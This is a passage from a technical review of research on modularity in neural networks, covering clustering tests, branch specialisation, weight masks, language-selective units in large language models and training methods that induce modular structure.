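- The visualisation score. Feature visualisation starts with an arbitrary picture and changes its pixels step by step to excite chosen neurons as strongly as possible. If a single picture can strongly excite the whole group, its neurons probably process related features.
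- The certainty of the network's answer when it receives that picture. If the picture leads the network to choose one class with confidence, the group may be tied to that class.

### Beating random groups

To combine the results for a whole network, Hod and colleagues ranked each group against its random counterparts. A group that beats all 19 comes first out of 20 and gets the value p = 0.025, in the middle of the lowest twentieth. A group that loses to all of them gets 0.975. With n groups, the Fisher statistic is

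F = −(1/n) Σ ln p

If the clusters are no better than random groups, F should be about 0.98. The researchers calculated how unlikely a higher value would be and corrected for the large number of tests.

Because of the logarithm, F depends mostly on groups with very low values of p. A group that does better than all its random counterparts contributes 3.69 to the average, while one that does worse than all of them contributes only 0.03. If a network had equal numbers of these two kinds of group, F would be 1.86, far above 0.98. A high F therefore means that a network has more outstanding groups than chance would produce, but a typical group may still be unexceptional.

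The table shows, for each network, how many of the four clustering methods gave a significantly high Fisher statistic.

| Network and pictures | Importance | Range across classes | Visualisation score | Certainty of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Small convolutional, digits | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
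| VGG-19, ImageNet | not tested | not tested | 4 | 0 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 4 | 0 | not tested | not tested |

Importance gave a positive result in 19 of 20 cases. The visualisation score did so in 15 of 20, but never for the small convolutional networks. The two measures tied to particular classes mostly gave null results, so the groups rarely divided the classes between them. They may still perform useful sub-tasks, since a group that detects wheels would help with cars, lorries and buses.

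No clustering method was clearly the best, which surprised the researchers, who had thought that clusters made without running the network might be worse. The fully connected networks had higher importance scores when the clusters came from weights (F was 2.13 and 2.05) than when they came from correlations (1.46 and 1.69). In the CIFAR-10 networks, clusters from correlations had much higher visualisation scores (2.34 and 2.67) than clusters from weights (1.46 and 1.00). But that comparison isn't quite fair. Neurons whose activity rises and falls together are already likely to respond to the same picture, so the score partly tests for the property that defined the clusters. The clusters made from weights provide more independent evidence.

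### How large the differences are

To estimate the size of an effect as well as its significance, Hod and colleagues averaged the quantity

2x/(x + μ)

over the groups, where x is a group's score and μ is the average score of its random counterparts. A value of 1 means no difference, and 1.2 corresponds to a score 50% higher than that of random groups.

For importance, the average was clearly above 1 in only five of the 20 cases, four of them in VGG-16. There it ranged from 1.06 to 1.21, so disabling a typical cluster did very roughly 13 to 50% more damage than disabling a random group. In 13 cases the average was below 1.

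Those 13 cases are weaker evidence against the clusters than they appear, because the formula is biased downwards when damage is uneven. If half of all random groups did no damage and the other half did twice the average, the quantity would be 0 for the harmless groups and 1.33 for the others. Random groups would then average 0.67 when compared with themselves. A value below 1 therefore doesn't show that clusters matter less than random groups, though it doesn't support the idea that they matter more.

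The effect on the visualisation score was largest in the CIFAR-10 networks, where clusters made from correlations scored about twice as high as random groups. The advantage was about 10 to 20% in the ImageNet networks and at most 5% in the fully connected networks.

Redundancy could produce both kinds of result. A group of near-identical neurons is coherent by definition, and it may be important because disabling the group removes every copy at once. Hod and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that duplicates are the whole explanation. First, correlations should pick out duplicates more readily than weights do, yet clusters made from correlations weren't reliably better. Second, they trained networks without dropout or a penalty on squared weights, which should have fewer duplicates, and reported that many scores rose. The second result is weak evidence because, for these networks, the paper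 lists exactly the same numbers for the effects of disabling groups as for the visualisation measures, which is probably a copying mistake.

The clearest evidence of a division of labour came from networks trained to add two digits in one picture. Hod and colleagues mapped the pixels associated with activity in each first-layer cluster. Almost every cluster responded more to one half of the picture, a bias that was much weaker in random groups of neurons. The researchers knew the parts of the task in advance, so they could check that the clusters matched them. But the result covers only the first layer, where a neuron's connections to the pixels largely determine which half of the picture it receives input from.

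In ordinary image classification, nobody has such a list of parts, and measuring importance and coherence can't produce one. An important group could perform several jobs, and a coherent one could respond to a feature that no person would recognise. Hod and colleagues recommend their method for finding groups that deserve closer study. Filan likewise says that only some of the groups are important and coherent. *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, a workshop paper by Casper, Hod and colleagues, makes a stronger claim, describing image networks as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". "Often" is fair for some designs, but "highly" is hard to reconcile with published networks whose clusters were at most five percentage points better than a random shuffle.

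### How functions sort themselves into branches

In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied networks with built-in divisions. Engineers sometimes split a layer into branches, which process information in parallel and can't exchange it until they rejoin. The split doesn't assign jobs to the branches, so the researchers could check whether training does. They found that related features often gather in the same branch.

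The oldest example is AlexNet, the 2012 network that drew wide attention to deep learning. Its designers split the first two layers in half so they could train it on two graphics processors. In the first layer, one half came to detect black-and-white edges and stripes, and the other broad patches of colour. The same specialisation appears when researchers retrain AlexNet, divide the early layers of other designs into two branches, or train on photographs of places instead of ImageNet.

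Voss and colleagues found further cases deep in InceptionV1, an earlier relative of Inception-V3. In one layer, all nine detectors for black-and-white versus colour are in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. If features landed in branches at random, the probability of this would be less than one in 100 million. In the next layer, all 30 curve-related features are in a branch with 96 of the 480 neurons, and the probability of that happening by chance is below one in 10²⁰.

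Those odds rule out coincidence, but they don't show that the split into branches is responsible. Both branches also have larger filters than their neighbours, so each neuron takes in a bigger patch of the picture, which may suit some features better. Voss and colleagues reply that the two layers contain fairly similar features, so if filter size were the whole explanation, curves should also have gathered in the first layer's branch and colour detectors in the second's. AlexNet avoids this problem because its two halves have the same design. In its later layers, however, Voss and colleagues saw only dozens of small clusters of neurons, and found it hard to be sure that these weren't patterns in noise.

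They suggest that branches specialise through a feedback loop. Suppose the first layer of one branch happens to start with slightly more colour detectors than the first layer of the other. The second layer of that branch can then build colour features more easily, which makes further colour detectors in the first layer more useful. This small difference could grow until the branch handles most of the colour. Chance could explain which branch handles colour, but not why colour separates from edges every time, when many other divisions are possible.

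They suggest this consistency arises because ordinary networks already contain the same groups, and branches merely make them visible. To test this, they examined the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, which have no branches. They ignored the signs of the weights and used singular value decomposition to find the main patterns in how strongly neurons in one layer connect to neurons in the other. The strongest pattern separated colour from black and white, and the second seemed to separate fine detail from coarse. They found the same patterns in a copy of the network trained on photographs of places.

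This doesn't show that the unbranched layers contain two distinct clusters. The technique places neurons along a scale, and they could be spread evenly along it. Voss and colleagues also report no comparison with shuffled weights. But the result suggested that a network with more than two branches should divide its features by fineness as well as by colour. They trained a small network whose first layer had four branches. One branch specialised in fine black-and-white detail, one in medium detail that was mostly black and white, one in medium detail in colour, and one in coarse patches of colour.

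## Specialised parts in multi-task networks and language models

Ordinary image classification has no agreed list of sub-tasks, so some researchers choose tasks whose parts they know in advance, such as a mixture of additions and multiplications, and look for the part of the network that does each one. Language models are harder to study this way, but they perform so many different tasks that researchers can at least ask whether grammar and arithmetic depend on the same neurons.

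### Finding the weights a sub-task needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules among individual weights. They point out that two sub-tasks can share a neuron without sharing any computation, because they may use different weights into and out of the neuron, which then does little more than pass signals along.

They first train a network on the whole task and freeze its weights. They then learn a mask, which marks each weight as kept or removed. Each weight i has a score, lᵢ, and the probability of keeping it is

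P(keep) = 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ))

Each weight starts with a 0.9 probability of being kept. At each step, the procedure draws a random mask, runs the masked network on a single sub-task (only the additions, for example), and adjusts the scores by gradient descent. Masks can only keep or remove weights, because rescaling them could make the network compute something else. This binary choice has no useful gradient, so the procedure uses the gradient of a smooth approximation. A penalty proportional to the sum of the scores encourages the removal of weights the sub-task doesn't need. The weights whose final probability is above ½ form the module for that sub-task.

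Csordás and colleagues run each module alone to see which sub-tasks it can perform, then invert the mask to see what the rest of the network can do without it. They look for specialisation, which means that the network uses different modules for very different functions, and for reuse, which means that the same weights perform a given function wherever it occurs.

To test specialisation, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100, with an extra input specifying the operation. The masks for the two operations overlapped more in the first and last layers than in the hidden layers, which suggests some specialisation. The overall overlap is hard to interpret, because multiplication needed about 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if multiplication had used every weight that addition used, the shared weights would have made up only 26% of all the weights in use.

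The researchers also applied the mask for one operation while requesting the other. A feedforward network, in which signals travel only from input to output, tended to perform the operation its mask was trained for instead of the requested one. An LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in memory, tended to give invalid answers, so its two operations were probably more intertwined.

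### Learning the same sum twice

In the test of reuse, a network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d, again modulo 100. Each sum had its own inputs and outputs, but a single adder between them could have computed both. The feedforward network received only one pair at a time, because it couldn't have used the same neurons for two sums at once.

| Test | Feedforward, first sum | Feedforward, second sum | LSTM, first sum | LSTM, second sum |
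|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the weights for the first sum | 100% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| All the other weights | 20% | 94% | 2% | 100% |

Guessing would give the right answer 1% of the time. The weights for the first sum were therefore useless for the second, and removing them did little or no harm to the second, so the networks had learned addition separately for each sum. Csordás and colleagues conclude that whether two computations share weights depends more on where their inputs and outputs are than on whether the computations are alike.

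They suggest that routing is the obstacle. To reuse an adder, a network has to convert numbers from different places into the same format, send them to the adder and then send the answers to different outputs. An ordinary network has to do this with the same kind of weights that do the calculation. Saxe and colleagues' analysis of the race between pathways suggests another reason. Shared machinery wins that race when many routes can use it, and here there were only two.

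More repetition didn't help much in a further experiment, although its training procedure was different. The network learned to read digits whose pixels were scrambled differently for each task. A new first layer could undo each scrambling, so the later layers could have stayed the same. The researchers retrained the first layer for each task and froze the other weights that earlier tasks had used. The network still shared few weights between tasks until it ran out of free ones. It shared many more when the masks were initially set to strongly favour weights already in use, but a designer would usually have to know in advance which weights to share.

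Csordás and colleagues also examined networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. They trained the networks on all kinds of commands, then trained masks on restricted sets, including one in which "jump" appeared only on its own while other actions appeared in combinations. If a network applies a general rule for "twice", a mask trained on this set should keep every weight the rule needs. But the masked networks did much worse on the combinations left out of the set. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half of the last layer's weights for the "jump" output. The researchers infer that the networks recognise particular patterns of words instead of applying reusable rules. The test is harsh because the penalty used in training the masks also removes backup weights that make a rule more reliable but aren't essential to it.

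In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the same method found weights that mattered mainly for one class. When the researchers trained a mask without pictures of aeroplanes, the masked network did much worse on aeroplanes but only slightly worse on the other classes. It misclassified many aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues had found that clusters of neurons rarely specialised in different classes. Both findings can be true, because classes can share neurons while using different weights, and because each mask, unlike the clusters, came from a search aimed at one class.

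### Sub-routines within one task

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, used masks to look for pairs of sub-routines that contribute to a single answer. In one task, the network sees four pictures, each containing two shapes, and has to pick the odd one out. In three of the pictures, one shape is inside the other and touches it. The fourth breaks this rule. The network might detect "inside" and "contact" with separate sub-routines, or it might learn a template for the combination.

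To find out, the researchers trained a mask for "inside" and tested the resulting sub-network on examples where the odd picture broke only the "inside" half of the rule and on examples where it broke only the "contact" half. A sub-network for "inside" should do better on the first kind, and the rest of the network should do better on the second. If the network had learned only a template, there should be no difference.

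The results were mostly in the direction expected if the networks had separate sub-routines, both for image networks and for BERT-Small, a small language model that had to pick the odd sentence out by its grammar. But the separation was often incomplete. When the rule combined contact between shapes with the number of shapes, ResNet-50 seemed to use a small, separate sub-network to detect contact, while the parts that handled number were more spread out.

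A mask can also pick out a sub-routine that the original network never used, because choosing which weights to keep is a form of training. Lepori and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure on networks with random weights. Only three of the six results for ResNet-50 differed significantly from those of the random networks. The method had produced what looked like a sub-routine in networks that had learned nothing, so a successful mask is weak evidence without this control.

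A BERT-Small pretrained on general text developed separate sub-networks more reliably than one trained from scratch. Pretraining gave no such benefit in the image networks. Lepori and colleagues didn't test whether a network would reuse a sub-routine in a different context. Their results don't contradict those of Csordás and colleagues, because ordinary training can separate two different functions and still learn the same function separately for different contexts.

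### Two modules and the links between them

Béna and Goodman, whose pairs of digit-reading modules showed that clusters need not divide the work, approached the problem from the other side, by building the modules in and varying the links between them. Whether the two digits were both odd, both even or one of each determined which one the network had to report. The researchers measured specialisation in three ways:

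- Probing, in which they trained a separate small network to read each digit off one module's activity.
- Ablation, in which they trained a read-out on both modules and then silenced one of them to see which digit suffered.
- Correlation, in which they kept one digit fixed, changed the other, and checked how similar a module's activity remained.

For each measure, they corrected for the score expected by chance and subtracted the module's score on one digit from its score on the other. If F₁ and F₂ are these differences for the two modules, the network's specialisation is

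F = |F₁ − F₂|/2

Suppose a probe reads a module's own digit correctly 95% of the time and the other module's digit 55% of the time. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so the scores corrected for guessing are 0.94 and 0.5, and the difference is 0.44. If the other module gives the same results with the digits swapped, the network's specialisation is also 0.44.

By all three measures, specialisation rose sharply only when almost no links remained. Q is a poor guide in this range. Of the 625 possible links in each direction, about 69 remain when Q reaches 0.4 and one remains when it reaches 0.498, so removing the other 68 greatly increases specialisation but raises Q by only about 0.1.

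Of the resource limits, module size mattered most when both modules received both digits. When each module received only its own digit, the number of links between the modules was the main factor, because information about the other digit could arrive only through those links. A narrow layer of five neurons between the modules and the output also increased specialisation, as did giving the modules different kinds of input (letters from two separate parts of the alphabet). Making the two digits match more often reduced specialisation, because each digit then revealed a lot about the other.

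When each module had its own output and the network used the more confident one, one module often determined every answer while the other supplied context. This network was less specialised by the researchers' measures, because the module determining the answers needed information about both digits. They acknowledge that this split could itself count as a division of labour.

Specialisation also changed while a network was running. It dropped as soon as well-connected modules exchanged signals, and kept falling when the images were noisy. When one digit appeared before the other, the module whose own digit had not yet appeared began to specialise in the visible one. A single measurement at the end of a run would not show these changes.

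Networks without built-in modules can also develop specialised parts. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. In a 2022 study by Dobs and colleagues, networks trained to recognise both faces and objects separated into a sub-network for each. In a 2019 study by Yang and colleagues, recurrent networks trained on many tasks developed groups of neurons that were each active during only one task.

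### Early evidence from language models

Language models learn by predicting the next word or word fragment in text, without being given a list of sub-tasks. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023) reported that individual neurons still specialised mainly in one function. It grouped neurons using the structure of mixture-of-experts models, which divide neurons into "experts" and usually activate different experts for different inputs. Neurons with the same function tended to gather in the same experts, and disturbing an expert's activity significantly affected its function. The grouping also stabilised earlier in training than the individual neurons did, so the modules may have formed before their finer details.

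The 2023 post *LLM Modularity*, which credits Lucius Bushnaq's work on modularity as its inspiration, describes an attempt to remove a language model's ability to write code while keeping its other abilities, and the reverse. The two were only partly separable, with a reported separability of roughly 65 to 75%. In *Dissecting Large Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots chose which neurons to remove by comparing each neuron's importance for one ability with its importance for the whole model. They concluded that neurons are specialised, in that some are more crucial than others for a given task.

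A network without any modules could meet that definition. For example, each neuron might contribute to two unrelated tasks by independent random amounts that follow an exponential distribution, so that most are small but some are large. The 0.1% of neurons that contribute most to the first task would contribute about eight times the average amount to it, but only an average amount to the second. If the damage from disabling neurons adds up, disabling these would hurt the first task about eight times as much as the second, even though the neurons form no groups and almost all of them serve both tasks.

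Comparisons with random neurons have the same weakness. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling the neurons most important for adjectives in Llama-3, a language model from Meta, changed the part of speech in 59% of cases, compared with 4% for random neurons. Disabling the chosen neurons in the imaginary network would also do far more damage than disabling random ones. A better test is to choose neurons using one task and disable them during other tasks of the same kind. The imaginary network would fail this test, because neurons important for one task would have only average importance for the rest.

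### Language-selective units

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. Volunteers in a scanner read sentences and lists of invented words, and the language areas are those that respond more to the sentences. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave 18 language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, all twelve words long. They recorded the outputs, or units, of each block (one of the repeated stages that make up a transformer) and selected the units that responded most reliably to the sentences. A model with 32 blocks and 4,096 units per block has 131,072 units, so the top 1% is about 1,300.

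Disabling 1% of the units in this way severely impaired the models' language. Before the units were disabled, all ten models in this part of the study completed "The quick brown fox" with the familiar ending. Afterwards, the five whose output the paper shows produced strings such as "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Disabling the same number of random units left most of the original completions unchanged. On three sets of language tests, disabling just 0.125% of the units caused a large drop in scores, while disabling random units had little effect.

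These tests differed from the sentences that AlKhamissi and colleagues used to select the units, which makes the result stronger than if they had reused those sentences. The units also responded more to sentences than to scrambled sentences, equations or computer code, as the brain's language areas do. But the damage varied between tests. It was severe for judging whether a sentence was grammatical, for example, and much milder for deciding whether a passage answered a question.

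Some people with damage to their language areas can still do arithmetic and reason about other people's beliefs. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that a language model without its language units can't understand instructions, so it fails at every task posed in words. The units therefore aren't a language module in the human sense. If they serve everything the model does, the selection method may have picked out units for reading text in general. The result shows that the models depend on some units much more than others, but not that language is separate from their other abilities.

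The same approach gave inconsistent results for other abilities. To find units for demanding reasoning, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard with easy arithmetic. To find units for social reasoning, they compared ten stories about a person's false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or map. They found evidence of specialised reasoning units in three of the ten models they tested, and of specialised social units in four. In the others, disabling the selected units had no clearly different effect from disabling random ones.

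AlKhamissi and colleagues tested no model above 13 billion parameters and suggested that larger models might be more specialised. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters, including five that could also process images. They disabled the 1% of units with the highest activation for a task, the 1% with the lowest, or a random 1%.

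Across three tests of social reasoning and three of mathematics, disabling the top units did not cause significantly more damage than disabling the controls. In one mathematics test, disabling the bottom units did the most damage. This may be because a block's outputs can be negative, so the units with the lowest values may be strongly active in the negative direction. In all three social tests, disabling the mathematics units did more damage than disabling the social reasoning units. Even so, using larger models was not enough to make this method work.

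### Choosing neurons by their effect

Han and colleagues found much clearer divisions in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They chose neurons by how much each one affected the answer instead of how strongly it responded, and they used neurons inside the blocks instead of the blocks' outputs. Their 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning, which depend on different networks in the human brain.

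Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers run the model on both and give every neuron the score

score = (activation on the first − activation on the second) × slope

where the slope is the effect of a small change in the neuron's activation on the model's preference for the right answer. If a neuron's activation is 3 on one problem and 1 on the other, and the slope is 0.5, its score is 1. The score estimates how much the preference would change if the researchers replaced the neuron's activation with its value from the other problem.

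For each task, Han and colleagues took the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores. They measured the overlap between two tasks' sets as the number of neurons in both divided by the number in at least one. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. A clustering algorithm that grouped the tasks using only these overlaps largely recovered the four domains.

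They then replaced the activations of each task's neurons and measured the loss of accuracy on all the other tasks, in percentage points.

| Domain of the disabled neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

This is the better test because disabling the neurons for one task harms performance on other tasks in the same domain, a pattern that the imaginary network with random contributions wouldn't show. However, the average loss within a domain, 25.9 points, is somewhat inflated because formal reasoning has 20 of the 46 tasks and so supplies about two-thirds of the within-domain comparisons. The average is about 19 points if the four domains count equally. Some tasks are also closely related, such as subtraction written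 in digits and subtraction written in words.

Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, so the neurons might respond to topics rather than carry out different kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, an older and much weaker model that couldn't do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 separated language from the other tasks but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning from one another. It may also represent topics less well than the large models do, so this comparison doesn't settle which explanation is right. They report that controlling for similarity of meaning in the large models left part of the overlap unexplained.

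Their method favours separation because it gives a score of zero to any neuron that is equally active on both problems in a pair, however much the model depends on it. It can therefore miss neurons used to read the problem, keep track of the instructions or prepare the answer, even if every task needs them. The results show that the neurons that distinguish one answer from another differ between domains, but the domains could still share a large number of other neurons.

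Even these neurons are not fully separate. An overlap of 3.0% means that two tasks from different domains share roughly 6% of their top neurons. Two random sets of this size would share about 0.1%, so the overlap is about sixty times what chance would produce. The true baseline is probably a little higher, because the top neurons are concentrated in certain layers. Han and colleagues also didn't examine whether neurons for the same domain connect mainly to each other, so their results are evidence of local specialisation but not of structural modularity.

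Han and colleagues argue that specialisation doesn't require pressure to save energy, since a language model's loss doesn't penalise active neurons. They suggest that specialisation protects each kind of reasoning from interference by the others, both while the model is running and while it is learning. But they tested finished models and didn't vary the training, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Their result is compatible with the experiments in which neurons stayed mixed without a penalty on activity, because those experiments tested whether each neuron carried a single variable. That is a much stricter requirement than having different top neurons for grammar and arithmetic.

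### The same model, different modules

The two ways of choosing units lead to opposite conclusions about language. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that disabling language units made a model fail at every task posed in words, whereas Han and colleagues found that disabling the language units they chose hardly affected other domains. Model size could contribute to the difference, but the methods also selected very different units. Sentences differ from invented words in almost everything that makes text meaningful, while "the key is" and "the keys are" differ only in number. Unsurprisingly, the first comparison finds units of general importance and the second finds units with a narrow grammatical role.

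Language models also seem to reuse neurons more than Csordás and colleagues' small networks did. Han and colleagues found that arithmetic problems in different formats rely on the same neurons, and Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, report the same for different kinds of grammatical agreement. All tasks in a language model share the same inputs and outputs, whereas separate inputs and outputs seem to have prevented reuse in the double-addition task. Language models are also trained on far more examples of each function, in far more contexts. However, tasks that use the same neurons may still use different weights, and none of these studies repeated the mask test on a large model.

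Starting from human categories may influence what researchers find. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models*, instead searched the Qwen2.5 models for groups of neurons without specifying any functions in advance. Their search rewarded modules whose neurons were active together and whose functions differed clearly from those of other modules. It did better than standard clustering methods, but some of the separation between its modules exists because the search rewarded it.

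*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* links a model's components to cognitive skills. It found clusters with distinct mixtures of skills, but none of the highly localised specialisation seen in some biological systems. It compares this pattern with the more distributed organisation of bird and small mammal brains, and suggests that further training should use interactions across the whole model instead of treating each cluster as a self-contained module.

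## Networks trained or built to be modular

Ordinary training usually produces only weak modularity, so several research groups have tried to strengthen it with a penalty, a restriction or a built-in division. The weighted-activity regulariser discussed earlier is one example. If such a method makes a network modular without hurting its performance, a modular solution to the task exists and gradient descent can reach it with help. This doesn't show that gradient descent would reach it unaided, and if anything the need for help suggests that it wouldn't.

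### Penalising links between clusters

The most direct approach is to add a measure of clusterability to the loss. The n-cut is awkward for this because it depends on a division into groups that can change abruptly when the weights change. Filan and colleagues instead used the eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian, because these change smoothly. Small eigenvalues indicate clusters, so penalising the second, third and fourth smallest rewards a network for dividing into four clusters.

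In the earlier graph of two triangles joined by one edge, for example, strengthening the joining edge slightly raises the second eigenvalue, with a slope of about 0.12. Strengthening an edge inside a triangle lowers it, with a slope between −0.01 and −0.04. Gradient descent on the eigenvalue therefore weakens the link between the groups and strengthens the links within them.

The researchers tested the penalty on networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, which read digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. Before pruning, the penalty made the networks less clusterable than their shuffled versions. After pruning, the share of connection strength leaving a cluster was 46% with the penalty and 59% without it, compared with 53% and 62% in the shuffled versions. Seven of the ten penalised networks were more clusterable than all 50 of their shuffled versions, compared with four of the ten trained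 without the penalty.

Filan and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small. It was negligible before pruning, but in the pruned networks accuracy on new digits fell from 93.4% to 89.6%, so mistakes rose by more than half.

Their second method changes only the starting weights. They randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then multiplied weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6 and all other weights between hidden neurons by 0.6, which keeps the average strength the same. Fully connected networks trained from these weights were more clusterable than those with ordinary starting weights, especially after pruning, and just as accurate.

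Gradient descent kept some of the clusters the network started with, even though the loss didn't reward them, so whether a network ends up with clusters depends partly on its starting weights. But the tags were random, so the surviving clusters needn't correspond to parts of the task. A milder version of the same method had much less effect in convolutional networks.

Satvik Golechha and others developed a different penalty, which discourages links between groups of neurons. *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024) reported that it produced clusters with separate, smaller circuits for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. (A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular behaviour.) *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) again found smaller circuits, but the clusters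 were no more specialised in particular tasks than those of ordinary networks.

Circuits can shrink without specialisation because the network has fewer connections. If two neighbouring layers of 512 neurons are each split into four equal groups, and each group connects to only one group in the other layer, three-quarters of the connections between the layers disappear. A circuit then has fewer connections to include, even if all four groups do the same job. Similarly, Béna and Goodman found that pairs of digit-reading modules often did not divide the work between them, even when they were wired separately.

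### Giving neurons a position

Connection costs worked well in simulated evolution, and Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, adapted the idea to gradient descent. They place every neuron at a point in space, with each layer in its own row, and add to the loss

λ · Σ (length of the connection) · |weight|

together with a similar charge for the biases. If all connections had the same length, this would be the ordinary penalty on absolute weights. With different lengths, the network pays more for a connection to a distant neuron.

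Weighting the penalty by connection length can favour a modular solution over a mixed one that the ordinary penalty scores equally. In the earlier system with two inputs and two outputs, the modular and mixed solutions to the first goal both have a total absolute weight of 2. Suppose each output sits directly above its own input, so that straight connections have length 1 and diagonal ones have length 2. The modular solution's penalty is still 2, but the mixed one's rises to 3 because half of its weight is on diagonal connections. The penalty is also 3 for the solution in which both outputs depend on the first input, which a penalty on the number of connections couldn't rule out. The task doesn't require this division, so it comes only from the positions of the inputs and outputs.

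Gradient descent can get stuck with two neurons in each other's best positions, because gradually moving a neuron's connections to another position would disrupt the network along the way. So at regular intervals, Liu and colleagues pick the neurons with the strongest connections and, for each one, make the swap within its layer that shortens the wiring most. The swapped neurons keep their connections, so the network's output doesn't change.

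In one test, a network had to output the sum and the difference of two products, x₁x₄ and x₂x₃. With the full method, it developed two parallel modules. With the penalty on absolute weights alone, it became sparse but not modular, and its error on new data was higher than with the full method. Another network learned two unrelated formulas with separate inputs and split cleanly into two modules.

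A third network had to output x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². One of its hidden layers had only three active neurons, one for each square, so the network reused each square instead of recomputing it. Csordás and colleagues found that ordinary networks learned addition twice instead of reusing it. Reuse was probably easier here because each square always comes from the same input, so the network doesn't have to route different inputs to the same neurons. A second copy would also increase the penalty.

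| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | With positions and swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas | Loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Formulas that share squares | Loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |
| A formula with an intermediate step | Loss | 0.00012 | 0.0013 |
| Addition modulo 59 | Accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |

Liu and colleagues call the drop in performance modest. The loss stayed small, but for two formulas it rose roughly eightfold and elevenfold. They judged modularity mostly by looking at diagrams of the connections, so there is no Q score or n-cut to compare with other methods. All the networks were small enough to train on a laptop within two hours.

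The addition network shows that branches that look separate in a diagram may not be able to do the task independently. The network looked like a tree with three separate branches, which Liu and colleagues compared to voters in a majority vote. But disabling any one branch cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. If each branch could work out the answer by itself, the other two should have outvoted the disabled one. More likely, each branch supplied partial evidence and the network needed all three, so the branches were wired separately but none did the whole task.

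*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* extends the length penalty to reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards how to act. Zhou and colleagues' method for learning which neurons to connect also gives each neuron a position but has no length penalty. It connects neurons in neighbouring layers only if they lie within a fixed distance of each other, and gradient descent adjusts both the positions and the weights to reduce the prediction error.

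In a further test on 32 randomly generated targets, with four hidden layers of 32 neurons, the average error was 27% lower than for fully connected networks. The wiring also matched the true dependencies between the pieces of a target more than three times as well as randomised wiring did. On all five kinds of target built from small pieces, their method used training data more efficiently than Liu and colleagues' method. So modular wiring can improve performance, at least when the task consists of parts and data is limited.

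### One module for each picture

The methods described so far act directly on the wiring and only indirectly on how the modules divide the work. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* instead leaves the weights unrestricted and lets only one module work on each input.

A layer of 512 neurons contains, for example, four modules. The network measures how active each module is when it receives a picture, keeps the most active one and sets the others to zero. The difference in activity also gives each module a probability of selection, and training adds two terms to the loss:

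(average uncertainty about the module for each picture) − (evenness of use across pictures)

Both terms are entropies, measured here in bits. If each picture goes to one module with probability 1 and the four modules are used equally often, the total is 0 − 2 = −2, the lowest possible value. If every picture goes to the same module, the total is 0 − 0 = 0. If all four modules are equally likely for every picture, it is 2 − 2 = 0. The loss therefore discourages both using a single module and choosing modules at random. It doesn't use the pictures' labels, so it can't directly determine which classes each module handles.

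The main network had three convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers of 512 neurons, and it sorted photographs into 100 classes. The researchers compared it with an ordinary network and with one trained using their own version of Golechha's penalty. They measured how much the choice of module revealed about a photograph's class, up to a maximum of 2 bits. For the networks that don't choose a module, they treated the most active of four blocks of neurons as the chosen one.

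In an ablation test, they also assigned each class to the module that most often responded to it, disabled that module, and compared the drop in accuracy on its own classes with the drop on all the others. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy | Information about the class | Ablation gap, second layer | Ablation gap, third layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.05 bits | 10.6 | 6.8 |
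| Penalty on links between groups | 57.7% | 0.07 bits | 21.9 | 13.9 |
| One module per picture | 57.8% | 0.94 bits | 11.0 | 18.2 |

The competing modules were far more specialised than the others by the information measure, though accuracy was about one percentage point lower. Related classes shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. Some of the increase in information follows from the method, since a network's choices must be confident and varied to carry much information. But such choices could still have been unrelated to the classes, so the connection with classes is a real finding.

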